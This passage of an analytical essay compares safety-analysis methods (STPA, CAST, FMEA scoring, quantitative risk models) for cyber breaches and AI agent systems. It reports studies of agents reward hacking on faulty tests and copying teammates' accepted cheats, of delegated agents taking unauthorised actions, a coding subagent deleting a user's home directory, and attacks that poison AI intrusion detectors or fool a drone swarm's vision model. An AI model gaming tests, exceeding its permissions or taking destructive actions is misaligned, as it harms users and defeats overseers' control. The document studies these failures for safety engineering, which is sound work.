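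Comer and Young report that executives who agreed on a strategy first could act in two days instead of two months. They present no measurements of security, and they say the work needed both subject experts and a facilitator because they departed considerably from the standard STPA procedure. Their project is good evidence that starting from losses can change a design, but only testing could show whether the finished centre would keep out a determined government.

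### A breach traced up through an organisation

CAST applies the same ideas to a breach that has already happened. *Cyber safety* (Salim, 2014), an MIT thesis, uses it to study an attack on TJX, a US retailer. Salim and Madnick (2016) published a shorter version. The attackers got in through the Wi-Fi network of a TJX shop in Miami in 2005, and TJX did not discover them until December 2006. By then they might have taken the payment card data of about 46 million customers. TJX lost more than $170 million.

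A CAST analysis has nine steps. Analysts first identify the hazard, which here was a payment system that allowed unauthorised access. They then identify the constraints that should have prevented it and the control structure that should have enforced those constraints. After reconstructing the events and examining the physical system, they move up the control structure one level at a time, asking why each level failed to control the one below. Finally, they look at coordination and changes over time, and make recommendations.

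| Level | What was inadequate |
|---|---|
| Shop | The Wi-Fi accepted any device and used outdated encryption; nobody noticed large downloads; staff collected personal details they did not need |
| Payment card system | It kept card data too long and sent it to the bank unencrypted |
| Company management | It had no formal policy on how long to keep data, and nobody was responsible for cybersecurity across the company |
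| Bank | It was supposed to ensure that TJX met the card industry's security standard, but relied on TJX's own yearly reports |
| State legislature | Massachusetts did not require retailers to meet the standard |

The bank was meant to enforce the standard, but its control over TJX was nominal. TJX was its customer and could take its business elsewhere, and the bank had no legal power to insist on compliance and no easy way to see inside TJX's systems. A diagram would show an arrow from the bank to TJX, and an analyst would have to ask what control, if any, that arrow represented.

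The weakness in the Wi-Fi encryption had been public knowledge since 2001, so any decent threat list would have included it, but people inside TJX already understood the risk. In November 2005 the company's chief information officer proposed saving money by putting off the upgrade and asked staff to agree that "the risks are small or negligible". Most did. The attack began about eighteen months before it was discovered, so the intruders were probably already in the network. TJX had the information, but nobody there had both the duty and the authority to act on it, which is the kind of gap CAST is good at finding.

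The analysis also shows drift. In 2000, when Wi-Fi was new, TJX installed it in more than 1,200 shops within about a year. A version with stronger encryption became available in 2003, while attackers were learning to exploit the old one. The shops became less secure although nothing in them had changed. Even the industry standard did not explicitly require the stronger encryption until 2006.

Salim and Madnick compared their recommendations with those of the US Federal Trade Commission and Canada's privacy regulator. The commission told TJX to make one or more employees accountable for information security, whereas Salim and Madnick recommended an executive with authority over it. They also made four recommendations that neither regulator had made. Unlike the Canadian regulator, they did not explicitly recommend better encryption and monitoring, although they say their recommendations would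 lead to both. An engineer in the Miami shop would probably have found the Canadian regulator's advice more useful.

Some of the explanations are also guesses. Salim and Madnick consider it plausible that managers underestimated the danger because TJX had never had a breach. They also suspect that Massachusetts wanted to seem friendly to business, but they did not investigate the legislature's reasons. An analyst who already knows the outcome can find a reason for it at every level, so the strongest findings are those that rest on documents, such as the memo.

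### How AI changes the feedback between attack and defence

Researchers at MIT's Sloan business school have studied how decisions like TJX's affect one another over time, and how AI changes those effects. Zeijlemaker, Lemiesa and colleagues (2025), in *How Does AI Transform Cyber Risk Management?*, combined a literature review, workshops with practitioners and policymakers, and an analysis of the ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel pipeline. *How AI Shapes Cyber Risk Management*, a shorter account, mentions three workshops with executives.

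Zeijlemaker and colleagues follow the pipeline attack stage by stage. The attackers entered with one reused credential, through a remote connection that did not require a second proof of identity. They then spread through the network, took control of it and stole data. The economic losses exceeded $5 billion. The researchers identify gaps in detection, network separation and contingency planning, and argue that AI could now speed up every stage for both attackers and defenders.

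The model also includes a "capability trap", in which managers under pressure put off patching, monitoring and training. The delays cause more incidents later, which add to the pressure. TJX's postponed upgrade fits this pattern fairly well.

One of the three feedback loops they attribute to AI begins when an organisation uses an AI system to detect intruders. Attackers corrupt the detector so that it treats their activity as harmless, then break into the ordinary systems it was guarding. If the detector keeps learning from the activity around it, it learns to treat each missed intrusion as normal behaviour, which makes the next one easier to miss. Engineers call this a reinforcing loop, because the result strengthens its own cause. Defenders can counter it by continually retraining the detector and making it harder to fool. In STPA terms, the detector is a controller whose process model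 the attacker has changed. A worksheet row for "detector misses an intrusion" would record the first miss but not how it leads to more.

The other two loops involve decoy systems that mislead attackers, and malicious AI tools that keep producing new attacks until someone notices them. The loops describe what could influence what, but not how strongly, and Zeijlemaker and colleagues present them as a foundation for future simulations.

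Their most quotable figure is that only 15 per cent of investments in managing cyber risk are effective when complexity is rising. It comes from research involving more than 200 executives, not from the workshops or the pipeline analysis. The same MIT group often studies such decisions with a simulation game. *Combatting The Risk Reward Paradox to Manage Cyber Risk* describes four investment profiles from the results of one game. The best profile, which began with prevention and then strengthened detection and response, had 30 per cent fewer compromised systems and 6 per cent more profit. It is unclear whether the 15 per cent figure comes from a similar game, but if it does, it depends on the game's rules. That uncertainty makes it a poor estimate of the share of real security budgets that is effective.

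### A wargame with a drone swarm

STPA-Sec has been tested at least once against people trying to beat it, in a wargame by Walsh and colleagues. The system was a swarm of drones guarding the perimeter of a military base. One operator supervised the swarm through an AI agent that turned the operator's wishes into missions, while a computer-vision model looked for intruders. The defenders used STPA-Sec to anticipate attacks and choose protections, and the attackers used a modified version to plan attacks.

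In the modified analysis, the attackers picked the losses they wanted to cause. They did not know the system's design, so they worked out which responsibilities any such system must have. They identified five, including planning the mission, avoiding obstacles and recognising things worth reporting, and all five existed in the defenders' real design. Keeping a design secret may therefore protect a system less than its owners hope.

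Both teams listed the same four losses, but the defenders ranked injury and death first, while the attackers ranked the loss of sensitive information first. The teams also agreed on most hazards, but only the attackers recognized that a drone could become uncontrollable.

The attackers proposed 21 attacks, with these results:

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Was the attack relevant to the system? | 20 | 1 |
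| Had the defenders anticipated it? | 10 | 11 |
| Did it succeed at least partly? | 10 (3 fully, 7 partly) | 11 |

Walsh and colleagues describe three attempts to stop the system from raising an alert. Posing as friendly troops failed because the defenders had already planned a way to identify their own side. Diverting a drone from the real threat worked because the defenders had no protection against it. The result of the third attempt, deceiving the vision model, was unclear without a practical test.

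They also cite earlier research that criticised testers of generative AI for attacking the model alone and paying little attention to real-world harm. The wargame did better on this. Only two of the 20 attacks they list were aimed directly at a language model. The rest involved the sensors, the vision model, navigation, communications, the drones themselves or the person in charge.

Twenty-one ideas from one team are too few to support any general rate. Even if they were a random sample of possible attacks, the true share that defenders would fail to anticipate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 74 per cent. They were not, since one group thought of them together. No defending team used attack trees or a threat list, so nobody knows whether STPA-Sec helped the defenders anticipate the ten attacks they did. The totals also do not show whether those ten attacks were the ones that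 failed.

The exercise was small, but it was enough to disprove a claim of completeness. Defenders who used STPA-Sec missed a hazard and about half of the attacks, so organisations that use the method should have outsiders attack the result. Such an exercise can also show which protections need a practical test. The defenders had considered training the vision model to resist deception, but they will not know whether that works until someone tries to fool a real drone.

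## Do harms from AI systems come from failed parts or from interactions?

Past failures can help check what each method assumes about where harm begins. If most harm begins in parts, an investigator should usually be able to name one step that went wrong, and a system built from better parts should fail less often. If most harm comes from interactions between parts, failures should cluster where one component hands work to another, and the same model should behave differently when engineers rearrange the system around it.

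If the plant's dangerous work orders come from failed parts, a better language model would prevent most of them. But if they come from interactions, a better model would help very little as long as the search component keeps passing on text without its revision status.

Few people think harms come only from failed parts or only from interactions. Leveson treats component failures as one kind of cause, and Pan and colleagues list handoffs among their failure modes. The disagreement is about what share of harms comes from each source, so the obvious approach is to count them.

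### What the failure counts show

The best-known count of failures covers multi-agent systems, in which several AI agents divide up a task. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues collected 1,642 traces, or full records of a run, from seven software frameworks for building such systems. Six experts first read about 150 traces, averaging more than 15,000 lines each, and identified 14 failure modes. Three annotators then labelled 15 traces in batches of five, revising the definitions until their agreement reached 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model was tested against the experts' labels, scored 0.77 for agreement, and then labelled the full set.

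The 14 modes fall into three groups. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) quotes the shares from an earlier version, which covered just over 200 traces.

| Group | Example | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design | An agent repeats a step it has already finished | 41.8% |
| Misalignment between agents | An agent does not tell its supervisor what form a username must take, so every login fails | 36.9% |
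| Verification | Nobody checks the result, or the check is wrong | 21.3% |

In the full set, the first group's share is 44.2 per cent. On the simplest reading, a little over a third of the failures occur between agents. If checking is also counted as a relation between a worker and a checker, adding the third group raises that share to 58 per cent.

The first group is harder to place. Its five modes are ignoring the task's requirements (11.8 per cent), ignoring an assigned role (1.5), repeating steps (15.7), losing track of the conversation (2.8) and not noticing that the task is finished (12.4). All five look like faults of the model, but Cemri and colleagues class them as design issues because better instructions or a better workflow could prevent them. They say they deliberately looked for failures of that kind. Some evidence supports their choice. In one framework, which imitates a software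 company, the agent playing the product chief sometimes ended a discussion before the agent playing the chief executive had agreed. Giving the chief executive the final say raised the success rate by 9.4 per cent. Even so, an analyst who sorts failures by remedy could attribute nearly all of them to interactions, while one who sorts by which part made the mistake could attribute 44 per cent or more to the parts.

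Finding a failure mode in a run also doesn't show that it caused the failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies the same 14 modes to other agents and compares failed runs with successful ones. With one Google model, repeated steps appeared in 71 per cent of failed runs but also in 59 per cent of successful ones, so the repetition was often harmless. Incorrect verification appeared in 66 per cent of failed runs and only 14 per cent of successful ones, which makes it a much more likely cause. *MAESTRO* (2026) adds that different language models can give different explanations for the same failed run. The failures that Cemri and colleagues counted were unfinished coding, mathematics and general office tasks, mostly with models that are now old, and few would count as losses in Leveson's sense.

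In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) sampled 385 faults from 13,602 bug reports and code changes in 40 projects and sorted them into 34 types. The most common root cause was a data schema mismatch (28.0 per cent), in which one component produces data in a form that another cannot use. The second was dependency drift (21.9 per cent), in which outside software that the system relies on changes. Both are problems at an interface, and together they account for about half of the faults.

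This supports Leveson's view of where faults occur but gives little support to her view of method, because "library changes its output format" would fit easily on an FMEA worksheet. The sample also leans towards faults that programmers can fix, because it consists of closed reports and accepted code changes. Of the 385, 234 came from toolkits for building agents and 37 from finished applications. The sample would never include a failure caused by a supervisor having too many orders to read. Shah and colleagues surveyed 145 developers, and 83.8 per cent said that the list covered the faults they had met, though some wanted more on coordination between agents.

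*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) offers guidance for organisations that control all of their own agents. It describes six ways in which "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents", but does not count failures. The first is a cascade, in which one agent's error spreads and grows. At the plant, the assistant might report that a pump has one inlet valve, a second agent might order parts for one valve, and a third might schedule a crew for the shorter job. A cascade needs both an initial error and a path for it to follow, so it could be attributed to either a failed part or an interaction. Two of the other five are easier to test. Agents built on similar models may fail on the same inputs, and agents may copy one another's mistakes.

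Some schemes for classifying failures determine the answer in advance by which failures they include. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or organisations. They included only failures that stem from the separation between agents, so all 20 of their failure modes are failures of interaction. They also found no case in which an agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim, a result that doesn't depend on which failures they included. In one run, an agent working on an antitrust case wrote that an expert report had not been provided, although another agent had it and nobody had asked for it.

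In *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026) instead trace harm to individual agents' actions. They simulated economies, markets and social networks, then reran each crash or price spike with some of the agents' actions replaced by safe ones, to measure how much each action had contributed. A few agents and a few kinds of behaviour accounted for most of the risk, which is useful for deciding which agent to restrict. But their formula divides the whole risk among individual actions and doesn't measure interactions separately. If two actions are dangerous only in combination, it assigns half the risk to each.

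### The arithmetic of chains and second checks

Simple probability shows why working parts can still make an unreliable system. Suppose an agent carries out ten steps, each correct 99 per cent of the time, and a mistake in any step spoils the result. If the mistakes are independent:

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904

If an agent completes each step correctly 99 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it fails almost one ten-step task in ten, although no single step looks unreliable. Over 100 steps it would succeed only 37 per cent of the time. The same calculation also supports the case for better parts, because increasing each step's reliability to 99.9 per cent raises the ten-step success rate to 99 per cent without changing how the steps are arranged.

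Engineers usually protect a chain by adding a second check. If two reviewers each miss 10 per cent of errors, and their misses are independent, both miss an error only 1 per cent of the time (0.10 × 0.10). Now suppose half of each reviewer's misses have a shared cause, such as a false "current procedure" label that both trust. Both reviewers miss those errors, which make up 5 per cent of the total, and their other misses coincide by chance on about another 0.3 per cent. The pair therefore misses about 5 per cent of errors, five times as many as if their misses were independent, even though each reviewer's own miss rate is still 10 per cent. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. An FMEA that assesses each reviewer in a separate row can miss it, because each row would be correct.

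Independence is the main assumption behind a proposal to make agents reliable by voting. Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, suggest splitting a task into very small steps, giving each step to several models, and taking the majority answer. If five models each err 5 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong only when at least three err together:

10(0.05)³(0.95)² + 5(0.05)⁴(0.95) + (0.05)⁵ ≈ 0.0012

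That is roughly 0.1 per cent. When a vote is close, their system uses more models, up to 13, and they calculate an error rate of 3.4 per million steps. They work at the company Lyzr and report a 14,700-fold improvement in reliability across three business uses.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that models which err don't all give the same wrong answer. If one error in ten came from a cause that made all five models err together, the vote would be wrong at least 0.5 per cent of the time, over four times the calculated rate. If half did, it would be wrong at least 2.5 per cent of the time, and adding more voters would not help. Patel and colleagues justify assuming independence partly by running the models with different random settings. They also recommend mixing models from several companies, which is the better safeguard.

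### Copies of one model fail together

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, tested the independence assumption directly. They gave pairs of agents 18,000 tasks, 6,000 for each of three kinds of pair. In each task, the first agent did some work and handed it to the second. A fixed program, not an AI judge, decided whether each agent had broken a mandatory rule. The first agent always ran the same small model from Mistral, and only the second agent differed between the kinds of pair.

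| Second agent's model | Both agents failed | Expected if independent | Both failed, out of tasks where either did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 36.3% | 14.6% | 90.0% |
| Different model, same company | 38.2% | 19.9% | 73.6% |
| Different model, different company | 33.1% | 14.0% | 79.4% |

When two copies of one model worked together, the second was almost useless as a check on the first. Using a different model as the second helped, but less than one might hope, and choosing one from a different company made no consistent difference. The lower final figure in the middle row is misleading because the second model there was weaker and often failed when the first did not, which lowers the share of failures they had in common.

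In a handoff, the second agent may fail because it received bad work. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore also ran agents side by side, without letting them see each other's output, and the pattern was similar. In one of those set-ups, they kept two agents with identical models unchanged while changing a third agent. The pair's tendency to fail together did not change, so the shared model itself matters. The remaining overlap between different models may come partly from the tasks, since some are hard for any model. The agents failed on well over a third of the tasks, so the figures may not apply to stronger models that rarely fail.

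In the same results, both agents succeeded on 59.7 per cent of the tasks, whereas independence would predict 38.1 per cent. This is good for chains, because failures that coincide spoil fewer runs in total. A chain of ten steps that each succeed 99 per cent of the time could therefore succeed between 90 and 99 per cent of the time, depending on how far the failures overlap. A shared weakness makes a chain more reliable but a backup less reliable, and which effect will dominate cannot be predicted from each part's failure rate alone. Pan and colleagues therefore advise engineers not to multiply the reliabilities of agents without evidence that their failures are independent.

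### Permissions lost in delegation

Another experiment kept the models the same and changed how they were organised. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MasDrift*, wrote 600 ordinary office tasks in which the user allows some actions and reserves others for later approval. For example, an agent might have to draft a referral letter while also having access to a tool for faxing it. The tasks involved no attackers or misleading documents. The table gives averages over five models.

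| Arrangement | Tasks with an unauthorised action | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.4% | 85% |
| Eight agents working as equals | 0.6% | 86% |
| Supervisors, one level | 2.7% | 94% |
| Supervisors, two levels | 11.7% | 98% |
| Supervisors, three levels | 19.8% | 99% |

Layers of supervision made the system better at finishing the work but much worse at respecting the user's limits. The number of agents was not the problem, since eight agents of equal rank behaved much like one agent. Testing the models one at a time would not have revealed the effect of supervision.

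Judging from the traces, this seems to happen because a supervising agent, when restating the task for the agents below it, often keeps the goal but leaves out the restriction. More than seven in ten of the lost restrictions disappeared at the first handoff, whether the hierarchy had one level or three. Extra levels gave more agents the chance to act on instructions that already lacked a restriction, but did not cause more restrictions to be lost. Xu and colleagues caution that deeper hierarchies also involved more handoffs and more tool use, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of depth from the effects of those.

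People who put parts first can find support here as well. When every agent ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the models by this measure, unauthorised actions never rose above 1.5 per cent at any depth. Sol dropped the restriction more often than any other model when it delegated, but the copies of Sol that received the work mostly held back anyway. Then Xu and colleagues put Sol in charge of a cheaper model, GPT-5.4 Nano, which is how a company might try to save money. Across the four kinds of hierarchy they tested, the average rates were:

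- Sol throughout: 1.0 per cent
- Nano throughout: 9.4 per cent
- Sol supervising Nano: 24.9 per cent

The team that mixed Sol and Nano did worse than teams made up of only Sol or only Nano. Sol gave instructions that left out the limits, and Nano acted on them. Scores for either model alone would not have predicted this result.

Tests of remedies support the same conclusion. When Xu and colleagues had a separate program check each action against the user's original request, unauthorised actions fell in every configuration, and the share of completed tasks fell by only 1.6 percentage points overall. They also tried passing a list of permissions down the hierarchy with the work. This stopped the unauthorised actions completely, but the agents kept narrowing the list, and in the worst case the share of completed tasks fell by 36.3 percentage points. Both results support Pan and colleagues' advice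 to check each consequential action against the original authorisation.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found a larger effect with a smaller change. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code could not pass. An agent could submit correct code and fail the test, report the fault, or write code that cheated, which the instructions forbade. The study used 20,111 agents and six leading commercial models over 17 experiments.

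In the main experiments, 7 per cent of agents cheated when working alone. Among agents that could read a record of their teammates' work, 4 per cent cheated when the record held only honest work, and 94 per cent cheated when it included a teammate's cheating marked as accepted. The model and the rule against cheating were the same throughout.

Vaid then tried to find out which part of the record mattered. Adding one sentence, stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted, raised the number of single agents that cheated from 4 of 68 to 30 of 68. The sentence is true of most software projects, and few engineers would think of it as a hazard. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents that saw those cheats in the record went on to cheat. Agents can therefore learn a cheat from the record even when a reviewer has rejected it. At the plant, a rejected work order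 that stays in the repair records could have a similar effect.

In networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. After a warning that named the faulty test and the rule, 20 per cent of agents copied an unmarked cheat, but 82 per cent copied one marked as accepted in the record.

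Interactions don't fully explain the spread of cheating, because it began with a failed part, a broken test. The model also mattered. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Fixing the test or choosing that model would have prevented the spread. In the large networks, the cheating also didn't carry over to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one bad test, so the study shows how readily cheating can spread but not how often it does in real workplaces.

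### One deletion, two explanations

Both sides can explain a July 2026 incident that Xu and colleagues describe. A user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to clean up one project folder. Codex passed work to a subagent running GPT-5.6 Sol, which issued a delete command that destroyed most of the user's home directory. OpenAI confirmed what had happened.

An FMEA team would start with the subagent. The failure mode is "deletes files outside the named folder", and the worst effect is the permanent loss of someone's work. OpenAI's explanation for this kind of behaviour is that the model is too eager to finish and treats an action as allowed unless the user has clearly forbidden it. The obvious actions are to train the model further and add a filter that blocks sweeping delete commands.

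An STPA team would start with the constraint that no agent may delete anything outside the folder the user named, and ask what enforced it. OpenAI traced the deletion to an agent with full access to the file system, which the request had never authorised. Apparently only the model's own judgement limited what it could delete. Two weeks earlier, in the document it published with the model, OpenAI had warned that Sol could take destructive actions that a task did not call for. The team would also ask who, if anyone, was responsible for narrowing the permissions in response.

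Both explanations are true, and they lead to different fixes. Limiting the agent to one folder would have prevented this deletion whatever the model did. That limit would not help a user who wants an agent to tidy the whole disk, because such an agent needs wide access and has to be trustworthy with it. The control explanation is more useful when the operator can restrict the agent's access, and the part explanation matters more when the job requires wide access.

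### Records that would settle it

In several of these cases, the harm needed both a weak part and a bad arrangement. Changing the model in the three-level hierarchy cut Xu and colleagues' figure from 33.5 per cent to 1.0 per cent. Keeping the worst of those models but using it as a single agent cut the figure from 33.5 per cent to 0.2 per cent. When harm depends on both, it makes more sense to ask which change would prevent more harm in a particular system than to ask what share each caused. An operator needs records of real use to answer that.

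Engineers already have a way to estimate part of the answer. Pan and colleagues describe a study of a simulated self-driving car, in which researchers introduced errors into two modules that detect objects and one that works out the car's position. They modelled the errors in each module as a sum:

error rate of a module = its own baseline rate + the rate of errors set off by the other modules

Models that treated the modules as independent fitted the data less well. With similar records, the plant could separate the assistant's own mistakes from those caused by other components. If it logged 40 wrong work orders in 10,000 requests, and the statistical model attributed 10 to the assistant and 30 to the search component's output, a better language model could prevent at most a quarter of the errors.

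Operators of AI agents still lack field records, and these would have to cover more than failures and amount of use. Pan and colleagues would also include what agents passed to one another, where each piece of information came from, which checks were independent, and how the agents were connected.

The sum also leaves out cases in which no module made an error, as with the Mars lander. To catch those, the plant would have to start each record from an injury, release or near miss, and note who had approved the assistant's permissions, which procedures had changed that week, and how many orders the supervisor had to read that morning. It would need the same details for ordinary mornings, for comparison. It should also change the language model and the search results at different times, so that it can tell from the records which repair helped more.

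## Can AI failures be scored and ranked by likelihood?

Most operators don't have such records yet, but they still have to decide which failures to work on first. Engineers usually set these priorities with a score, and most scores depend on an estimate of how often each failure will happen.

### Multiplying ranks

An FMEA team calculates a risk priority number (RPN) for each failure by multiplying its ratings for severity, occurrence and detection. Suppose the plant's team adds two rows to its worksheet. In one, the assistant gives a work order the wrong priority and a job starts a day late (3 × 4 × 4 = 48). In the other, it gives the isolation steps for the wrong pump and the technician opens a pump that is still live (9 × 2 × 2 = 36). If the team ranked failures by RPN, it would work on the late job first, even though the pump error is more severe.

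The ratings are ranks, so a severity of 8 is not twice as bad as a severity of 4. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) points out that multiplication has no defined meaning on such a scale, and that FMEA's severity scale mixes annoyances, lost functions and threats to safety.

The order of two rows can depend on what the ratings stand for. If each step on each scale meant a tenfold increase, the team should add the ratings instead of multiplying them. The wrong pump would then score 13 and the late job 11, so the wrong pump would be 100 times as great a risk as the late job.

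Multiplication also produces an uneven scale. The 1,000 possible combinations of ratings give only 120 different products, with none between 901 and 999, according to *Risk analysis for long term disposal of radioactive nuclear waste* (2018). Twenty-four combinations give an RPN of 120, including 10 × 3 × 4 and 2 × 6 × 10. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* calls the method "seriously flawed from a technical perspective", partly because equal scores can mean very different things. Averaging several people's ratings also has no sound basis, according to the *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026). That radiotherapy study lists these weaknesses but still uses an RPN-based analysis.

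Some rankings hold whatever the numbers stand for. The plant's row for a superseded procedure (9, 4, 7) is at least as bad on every scale as its row for a missing step (9, 3, 6), so it belongs higher. The duplicate work order (2, 6, 2) is less severe than both but more frequent, so ranking it last requires a judgement about severity. Nobody at the plant would dispute that judgement, but it does not come from multiplying the scores.

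### What Action Priority repairs

In 2019 the American and German car industry associations replaced the RPN in the industry's main FMEA handbook with a method called Action Priority (AIAG and VDA, 2019). The team looks up its three ratings in a table that labels each of the 1,000 combinations high, medium or low priority. Severity carries the most weight, then occurrence, then detection. SAE International's *J1739* (2021), another FMEA standard used by carmakers, also introduced the method.

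The trade magazine Quality Digest (2020) describes two failures with the same risk priority number (RPN) of 240. One, rated 10 for severity, 8 for occurrence and 3 for detection, can kill a customer. The other, rated 3, 8 and 10, causes a minor annoyance. A table that puts severity first can rank them differently. The older practice partly solved this problem by requiring attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, regardless of its RPN.

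The labels also come with instructions for the team. For a high priority, Relyence's *FMEA AP (Action Priority)*, a software company's help page, says the team must either recommend a better control or document why the current ones are acceptable. Action Priority also sensibly favors prevention. Because detection counts least, the plant would get less credit for checking revision numbers than for deleting old revisions from the index.

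However, the table sorts 1,000 combinations of ratings into only three priority labels, so many failures tie. An engineering manager with twenty high-priority rows and money for three changes still has to choose among them. A lethal failure can also get a low priority if the team rates it as extremely rare and easy to catch. The table combines the ratings better than multiplication does, but it can't correct a bad guess about how often a failure will occur.

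### When rare outcomes dominate

Instead of ranking failures, an operator can try to estimate risk as a quantity. Pan and colleagues suggest a simple measure:

risk ≈ P(violation) × expected severity of a violation

A violation here is any breach of the system's safety rules, and its expected severity is the average harm over all violations. The probability of a violation and its expected severity are both real quantities, so multiplying them makes sense. But the average harm is hard to estimate. Pan and colleagues write that the severity of AI agent failures is commonly heavy-tailed, meaning that most failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic.

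Suppose the assistant breaks a rule in 1 per cent of jobs. Of every 1,000 violations, 999 cost $100 each in staff time and one causes an accident costing $1 million. The expected severity is about $1,100 per violation, and the risk is about $11 per job, roughly $10 of which comes from the rare accident.

Now suppose the plant studies 200 violations to estimate the average. The chance that none of them is the catastrophic kind is:

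0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82

So about 82 per cent of the time, the plant will conclude that a violation costs $100, which is one-eleventh of the true figure. If exactly one accident occurs, the sample average will be about $5,100, nearly five times the true figure. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one accident, the plant would need about 3,000 violations, or 300,000 jobs.

Average performance can mislead in the same way. Boston and colleagues warn that a system with 87 per cent mean accuracy may be reliable on routine work but unpredictable on the complex cases that carry the most risk. Operators should therefore test severe cases deliberately instead of waiting for them to appear in a random sample. These tests can show whether a catastrophe is possible and whether the controls stop it, but not how often the dangerous conditions arise in normal use.

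### Counts need a denominator

The self-driving test cars showed that incident counts mean little without a measure of use, and this also applies when tracking one system over time. If the plant records 12 wrong work orders from 3,000 requests in May and 18 from 9,000 in June, the assistant's error rate has halved from 4 to 2 per thousand, even though the count rose. For this reason, Pan and colleagues use published incident stories only to classify causes, not to calculate rates.

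Even with good exposure data, incidents tend to cluster. For example, one faulty software update might cause a dozen failures in a week. Pan and colleagues analyzed self-driving test cars and found that Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much as a standard model of independent events predicts, and Pony AI's about three times as much. They widened their error margins to match. Without that correction, Waymo's record would have looked like weak evidence of improvement.

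The incident counts are also poor. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to model the risks of advanced AI. Participants worried that developers publicise successes more than failures and that sources disagree widely about damage. Databases of software vulnerabilities typically don't record whether an AI system helped to find or exploit a flaw, so analysts can't easily count AI-assisted attacks, let alone calculate their rate.

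### A probability for each step of an attack

When the incident record is this thin, analysts can try to build an estimate from smaller parts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how to do this for advanced AI. The researchers work at the research organisation SaferAI and want regulators to be able to limit AI risk as they do in aviation. US rules, for example, require that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

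Their method has six steps. Analysts choose representative scenarios, break each one into quantities they can estimate, and estimate those quantities for a world without useful AI. They then choose indicators of AI capability, such as benchmark scores, and ask experts how an AI with a given score would change each quantity. Finally, a computer draws thousands of values from the experts' ranges and combines them, which gives a spread of possible results instead of a single number. For cyberattacks, the combination is:

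annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × damage per success

Suppose 50 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5 per cent of attempts succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The annual harm is $50 million. Suppose also that each attempt has four steps, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, which multiply to 5 per cent. If AI raises two of those steps from 0.5 to 0.6 and lets each group make 25 attempts, the annual harm rises by 80 per cent to $90 million, although no single input rises by more than a quarter. Errors compound in the same way, so an analyst who overestimates the probability of each of ten steps by 10 per cent will overestimate the chance of success by a factor of about 2.6.

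The experts estimate each step on the assumption that the attacker has completed the one before, so the common objection that multiplying these estimates assumes independent steps isn't quite right. However, Murray and colleagues do treat the chance of success and the number of attackers as independent, although they expect easier attacks to attract more people. If success is equally likely to be 10 or 30 per cent, and those cases attract 100 and 300 attackers making one attempt each, the average number of successes is 50. Multiplying the two averages gives 40. Jackson and colleagues note that the work of modelling such links grows quickly, since ten quantities have 45 pairs.

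### Nine models of cyber misuse

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. The steps in each attack come from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics. For the model of ransomware against a small company, nine cybersecurity experts each had to give 50 estimates, then discuss and revise them. For the other eight, the estimates came from a language model simulating five different experts, and one human expert checked the results.

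AI as of October 2025 increased the expected harm in seven of the nine models and decreased it in the other two. Murray and colleagues attribute the decreases partly to the simulated experts, who expected AI tools to hinder skilled attackers and gave narrower ranges than the baseline. The decreases are therefore weak evidence about real espionage.

On the ransomware model, where both human and simulated experts gave estimates, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average. But for quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70 per cent lower. These differences multiplied through the model, so the human estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated one. The human experts had trouble too. One seems to have ignored the baseline and gave a figure three times lower, and another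 gave the same answer for every level of AI capability.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and say the models probably handle extreme losses badly. They publish the numbers so that other experts can see where they disagree, which is harder with verbal ratings such as "moderate".

The ranking may be more reliable than the numbers. Jackson and colleagues point out that two models can produce very different estimates of annual damage and still rate the same safeguard as more valuable. That would be enough for a manager choosing between the two safeguards. Agreement between the models is weaker evidence if both rely on the same experts or the same language model, because both could then contain the same mistake.

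### Why loss of control is harder

In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues expect the method to work for loss of control as well. They argue that loss of control, like cyber misuse, has an actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm, though they say this needs testing.

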